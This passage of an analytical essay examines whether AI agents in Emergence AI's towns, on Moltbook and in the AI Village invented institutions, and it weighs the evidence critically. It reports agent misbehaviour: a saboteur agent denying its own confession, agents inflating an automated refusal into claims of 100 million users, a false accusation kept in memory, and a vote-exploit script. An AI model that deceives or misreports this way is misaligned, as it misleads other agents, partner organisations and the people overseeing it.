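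| Memory | Events, diaries and relationships persist, and the prompt includes stored memories and summaries | No pressure to replace lost memory |
| Copying | Only a passed proposal can create an agent | No agent can multiply its own votes |
| Names | Ten fixed characters | No agent can escape its reputation by changing its name |
| Voting rule | Supplied at the start | Voting itself is not an invention |

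The agents kept their memories and could not copy themselves, so they had no reason to invent rules for amnesia or ballot-stuffing by copies. Human forms of reputation fit them reasonably well. In the Claude town, Anvil proposed an "Agent Reputation Protocol" with earned trust scores on the first day, and it passed. Attaching a score to a name is sensible for agents that keep their names and memories, so they were not blindly repeating a human template.

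Institutions that assume death also made some sense, because agents did die. Over the run, Lovely laid 47 bricks for a five-column monument to dead agents. Agents could also vote to remove an agent, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, calling it in its diary "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Tyl places this vote in the Gemini town, but all ten agents there survived. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026) places it in the mixed town, which fits the death toll.

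Many of the new laws follow closely from what the agents had been told. Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents on the first day, and its instructions had called for taxes and penalties, with the goal of an economy where "doing nothing is expensive". Anchor proposed that all public research claims must be testable, but under the original constitution a discovery already needed a verifiable result to be recognised. The Claude town added 32 articles to the constitution, compared with 15 in the mixed town and 12 in the Gemini town, but these counts don't measure how much the agents invented.

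The researchers even gave the agents a rule about copies. Article 4 of the constitution lets agents "evolve, fork, rename, or redefine themselves" and holds them responsible across all their versions and forks unless the other agents agree to release them. A similar law written by these agents would show only that they had read Article 4, whereas the same law from agents who had no such help would be good evidence that they had thought about being copied.

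The prompt probably discouraged agents from discussing whether their neighbours ran on the same model. It named the model that powered each agent but told agents not to mention their "inner workings" in speech or thoughts. An agent in the Claude town that suspected its neighbours had the same weights, and therefore the same blind spots, would have had to break this instruction to say so. If no town proposed one vote per model, that would therefore be weak evidence that agents wouldn't invent such a rule. A rerun could remove the instruction and add each resident's model to the list of neighbours that agents see every turn.

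The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents use a human template than of whether they would replace it. Given the same town hall, agents running one model passed nearly everything, those running another argued, and those running a third ignored it. Agents also readily took up lobbying, vote-trading and welcoming committees. They could have amended the constitution to change how votes counted, but because the 70% rule was in force from the start, they never had to devise a way to make decisions.

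### How far to trust the figures

Emergence AI ran each configuration several times but published figures from only one representative run per town. The researchers say each town's overall character stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied, but they don't give the range. Readers therefore can't tell whether another Gemini town would have voted 73% or 90% in favour, and the ten-point gap between the Gemini and mixed towns could be chance. The hundreds of votes don't help, because each town still counts as one observation.

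All five towns also had the same ten characters, so some results may depend on those characters. The models were the cheaper versions available in early 2026, and the researchers warn that flagship models might behave differently. They present the findings as illustrations of what the platform can reveal, not as a ranking of models or as claims about cause and effect.

The company also designed the towns, chose the measures and summarised the results with labels such as "collapse" and "dysfunction". Gizmodo pointed out that the company sells the "formally verified safety architectures" it recommends as the remedy for unruly agents. That gives Emergence AI a reason to emphasise the crime and chaos, though its bearing on the voting figures is less obvious.

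The company announced a second season on the *Emergence World* code page, with larger models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4) and again a mixed town. It appears to have published no results from that season as of early December 2026. A second season with the same rules would show whether the voting patterns are characteristic of particular models or change from one version to the next.

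## Reading the record of open agent communities

Emergence AI built its towns and decided what to record. On open platforms, agents with thousands of owners meet outside any experiment, and the record mixes the agents' ideas with those of owners, spammers and platform designers. Nobody can rerun these communities with one condition changed. A reader can still learn something from a reported institution by asking who proposed it, which of the agents' circumstances it addresses (such as being copied or reset), and whether anyone used it after it was announced.

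### Moltbook's first nine days

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum for AI agents that works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment, upvote and start topic communities called submolts. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, and each has a human owner who sets it up and tells it to join.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents that wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. It concluded that the agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. Zhang and colleagues identified these institutions by searching the text for keywords. Terms related to governance came up 99,952 times, but such a count can include jokes about courts as well as attempts to found them. Economic terms came up 99,379 times, yet *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* found that total trade on platforms built for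 agent commerce was effectively zero. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data.

The agents had little of the repeated contact that institutions depend on. Only 4.1% of the 148,273 pairs of agents that interacted had contact in both directions. Almost nine in ten comments replied to the original post instead of another comment, and 47.3% of submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation. About one agent in seven showed signs of belonging to a coordinated group. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names, so a bad reputation for any one name would have done its owner very little harm.

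Moltbook came with a voting system, so its agents didn't invent it, but they could have reacted to its abuse. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the study. An agent called CircuitDreamer published working code that exploited a flaw in the system by sending 50 votes at once.

Some agents objected to how others voted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blogger's review of the site's first weekend, an agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned against automatic upvoting, and a commenter suggested a way to enforce the quality of comments. Neither could change how the site counted votes. *Governance by Design* (2026) points out that Moltbook had no mechanism for carrying agents' norms into governance, and that Meta bought the site in March 2026. *MoltNet* (2026) found that posts in most submolts followed recognisable patterns and that members objected in words when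 a post broke them. Since agents could do little more than object, the lack of a working rule against ballot-stuffing is weak evidence that they wouldn't think of one.

### A religion about memory

Moltbook's best-known institution is Crustafarianism, or the Church of Molt, a lobster-themed religion whose five tenets include "Memory is sacred" and "context is consciousness". Zhang and colleagues describe a theology in which consciousness is a kind of moulting and adherents hope for lasting memory through backups of SOUL.md, the file that sets out an OpenClaw agent's character. These beliefs concern context resets, which the agents do undergo.

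The religion's form is entirely human. Its founding agent, Memeothy, is the First Prophet, the first 64 agents to join also became prophets, and prophets write scripture. Zhang and colleagues counted only 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its community, fewer than one subscriber for every 500 agents in their study.

Astral Codex Ten suggests testing whether a religion like this has any real effect by checking whether its followers obey its rules even in their ordinary work. If it forbids using tools on the Sabbath, for example, they should stop using tools that day. For the Church of Molt, the equivalent evidence would be that followers back up their files more often than other agents do, which counts of posts and subscribers can't show.

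It is also unclear who had the idea. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* reports that the founding agent's owner said it started the religion "while I slept". The blogger later doubted this, and suspected human guidance or a standing instruction to keep working on the religion. A search for owners' instructions to their agents found only a few, mostly versions of "be crazy" or "go viral". An agent with such instructions and lobster-themed software could found this religion without thinking much about memory.

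Other institutions were less durable. One agent founded a "Claw Republic" and wrote its manifesto. Another scheduled a strike for 1 March, which two others offered to join. The blogger concluded that the agents were "much better at founding things than continuing them", and blamed the models' limited ability to sustain long tasks. Those models were from early 2026, so newer agents might keep their projects going longer.

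### What posting times reveal about human direction

People may have written some of the posts on Moltbook. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that its claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and the news site 404 Media found that a flaw let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much people directed the agents.

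OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more for Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the times between posts divided by their average. An agent that waits 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient below 0.2. One that waits 12 minutes, 30 minutes, 10 hours, 18 minutes and 9 hours has the same four-hour average but a coefficient above 1.1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

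Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. The method requires at least five posts from each agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between.

Li also looked for the first agent to mention each of six phenomena that had attracted attention: talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism, manifestos against humans, cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages and the phrase "my human". None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li judged that four of them depended on people, that Moltbook's instructions had suggested "my human", and that the evidence on secret languages was mixed.

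An outage helped test the method. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and then cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

Li is probably right that people directed much of what happened on Moltbook, but the percentages are shaky. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that agents can post irregularly without human prompting, for example because another agent mentioned them, a laptop shut down or the owner ran out of credit. The outage could also have distorted the results. An agent with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient above 1.4, so it would be classified as human-influenced. The steps Li lists for the calculation don't include removing the gap.

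The check is weaker than it looks because the first agents to return were those with attentive owners, who may not have written their agents' posts. The 36.9% also seems to come from a version of the study that Li finished five days earlier, which classified agents with as few as three posts. The newer figure is 54.8%, which leaves a smaller gap. In the earlier version, irregular agents wrote more promotional posts and more often had owners without followers on X, which Li took as support for the method. In the newer version, neither the content of posts nor the owners' profiles were significantly linked to timing.

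The finding about the six phenomena is weaker than it seems. Li could classify the first author by timing for only four of the six. If each of those four had a 15.3% chance of being autonomous, there would be about a 51% chance that none of them was (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). All six phenomena became rarer after the outage, which Li reads as a sign that several of them had needed human effort. But mentions of "my human", which Li attributes to the platform, fell by a factor of 3.9, while mentions of Crustafarianism fell by a factor of 2.9, so a decline doesn't show that humans prompted a phenomenon.

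Some of Li's findings don't depend on the classification. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments up to 5 February, often within seconds of one another, so the volume of comments on Moltbook doesn't show what agents in general would say. Li also found that only about 1% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human social networks.

Regular timing doesn't show that an idea came from the agent either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that an agent could keep perfectly to its schedule while preaching a religion its owner had written into SOUL.md. Moltbook's instructions also suggested topics, including "AI/agent life". Routine technical posts may be a better place to look for the agents' own ideas, since people had less reason to fake them.

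### Complaining about memory loss and coping with it

The second most upvoted post that *Best Of Moltbook* found was a complaint in Chinese about context compression. The agent called its forgetting embarrassing and admitted registering a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first. It also shared coping tips and asked for better ones. The duplicate account shows how a reset can separate an agent from its reputation even when the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because its old record stays with the account it forgot.

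Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, offer an explanation for why complaints about forgetting are common. They examined the text that OpenClaw gives an agent whenever it writes. One file, SOUL.md, includes the line "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory." Another gives the agent a name and a persona, often with an animal metaphor. An agent that reads this every time it wakes doesn't have to discover that it forgets, and it can draw on many examples of sadness about forgetting in human writing.

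In one representative agent, the fixed material was about 25,300 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A typical post added about 200, less than 1% of the total. Dube and colleagues argue from this that the fixed material mostly determines what agents write. But size is a poor measure of influence, since Perrault and Wilder changed a model's choices by replacing one word.

Dube and colleagues also found that OpenClaw doesn't save what an agent reads on Moltbook unless the agent writes it down. An agent could therefore support a rule and have no record of it a few hours later.

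A way of coping with resets has to change what an agent can do after the next one. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook post that recommends writing three lines before each compression: the goal, the current state and the next step. An owner could test this by counting how often an agent repeats finished work with and without the three lines. The post alone doesn't show that any other agent adopted the practice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how OpenClaw silently prompts an agent to save lasting notes when compression is near, so the post may have refined a step that the software already took.

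*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* reports that the Church of Molt survived more than 600 malicious messages by developing "proof-of-soul", a way for members to verify one another. After an agent found an add-on that posed as a weather tool and stole passwords, others built tools within 24 hours for checking add-ons. These responses are better evidence than the tenets, because the agents were reacting to particular events and made something others could use. But the researchers took part in these communities and ran agents of their own, and one person coded all the material. They also acknowledge that people could post as agents, so the agents' owners may have helped.

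### Similar memory files and their common source

The same study found that many OpenClaw agents keep similar memory files. Its evidence is a month of daily reading on Moltbook and similar sites, where agents compared their set-ups. The pattern has four parts, and OpenClaw provides a starting point for each.

| Part of the pattern | What OpenClaw supplies |
|---|---|
| A long-term file of selected lessons | MEMORY.md, which the software loads in private sessions |
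| Daily logs | A dated file for each day, which the default instructions tell the agent to read |
| Notes on particular tools | TOOLS.md, which the software loads with the agent's other files |
| Reusable skills | Separate skill files, part of the standard set-up |

The study acknowledges most of this in its limitations section, which says that the agents "evolved from a common starting point rather than converging toward one".

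Shared habits may also come from owners, who write rules for their agents and edit the memory files. The study describes owners and agents working out together what is worth remembering. A habit common to many agents may have begun with a few owners who published advice.

The agents' own contribution is most likely to show where they departed from the defaults. One agent claimed to have cut its token use by 95% with a search index and stored results. Another proposed three layers of memory: the current thread, condensed notes and core directives. A third reported that rereading its own files had led it to invent memories. These posts address real problems for agents, although the three layers resemble the working, long-term and procedural memory of psychology textbooks. The study reports these claims but did not measure whether the agents' systems worked.

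A tester with access to the files could settle much of this. A file's history would show which lines came with the software, which the owner typed and which the agent added. Starting some agents with an empty folder would show whether they create the four parts without the template.

### The AI Village and its unreliable memories

The AI Village offers a rough version of that comparison because its software differs, giving each agent a single memory file. On 25 May 2026, the organisers made "Improve your memory!" the goal for the day. AI Digest, the research initiative that runs the Village, reports in *Improve your memory!* (2026) that most agents settled on a short core memory that pointed to a larger archive on GitHub, a site for storing code. They also agreed on a common format for listing the contents of their archives, so that they could find one another's notes.

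It is doubtful that the agents converged independently, as claimed in the account, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and which warns of possible errors. The organisers chose the problem, and their opening message suggested external memory and recommended researching the state of the art. The agents supplied the details, but they shared chat rooms while they worked.

One remedy that day has a clearer history. Claude Opus 4.7 had sent a colleague duplicate feedback even though its memory file contained a rule that should have prevented it. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 agreed and wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages by making the sender fill in a four-part note first. This may be the best example in the open record of a practice that fits agents, because it addresses a failure that an agent had just found in its own memory, though people use checklists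 for similar reasons. The script still works only if the agent remembers to run it, and the account covers only one day, so it doesn't show whether the habit lasted.

Many of the Village's records go unused. Kozobarich describes agents that write guides for newcomers but do not point newcomers to them, and others that rediscover lessons they have already written down. The agents can search the Village's history but do not do so routinely. AI Digest likewise notes that the agents spent much of the memory day building systems instead of using them.

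Shorter core memories could also make agents' summaries less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 cut its core memory file by 93%, to about 500 words. Claude Opus 4.7 kept seven rules to read in every session and moved the failures that led to them into a second file, to be opened when needed. An agent that never opens the second file can't tell whether a rule is well founded or a mistake.

Mistakes of this kind can damage another agent's reputation. During the Village's game with hidden saboteurs, the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure had been real, but the agents let their vote stand. One of them later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An agent that relied on this entry would have wrongly distrusted Claude Code.

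Accurate logs didn't always help. In the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped messages, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. A public ledger can support reputation only if agents trust it over another agent's confident denial.

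Outside the game, agents offered Heifer International, a charity, a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. They received a polite refusal, probably automated, and recorded it as proof that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

Agents with memories like these need a practice that ties each claim to something they can check. The Village came closest while raising money for Doctors Without Borders, when the agents adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". They directed donors to official donation links and public receipts so that nobody had to trust an agent's word. This suits agents that forget, because a receipt is valid whatever they remember. However, the agents put more work into verification than into finding donors, partly because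 their rules restricted contact with strangers.

The Village held its election because the organisers asked the agents to choose a leader to set the week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* reports that the vote ended in a three-way tie and DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff. A runoff is the usual human way to break a tie, and nothing about it depends on the voters being AIs. In a later project, an agent's memory record on AI Digest notes a "unanimous KEEP vote" on a model that the group had trained to lead it. The entry records the result but not the reasons, so a later instance would know that everyone agreed but not whether they had judged separately.

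Any group has to divide up work, whether or not its members forget, so human ways of doing it may also suit agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that agents on a shared board adopted named owners, holds, vetoes and a designated successor, all of which human project teams also use.
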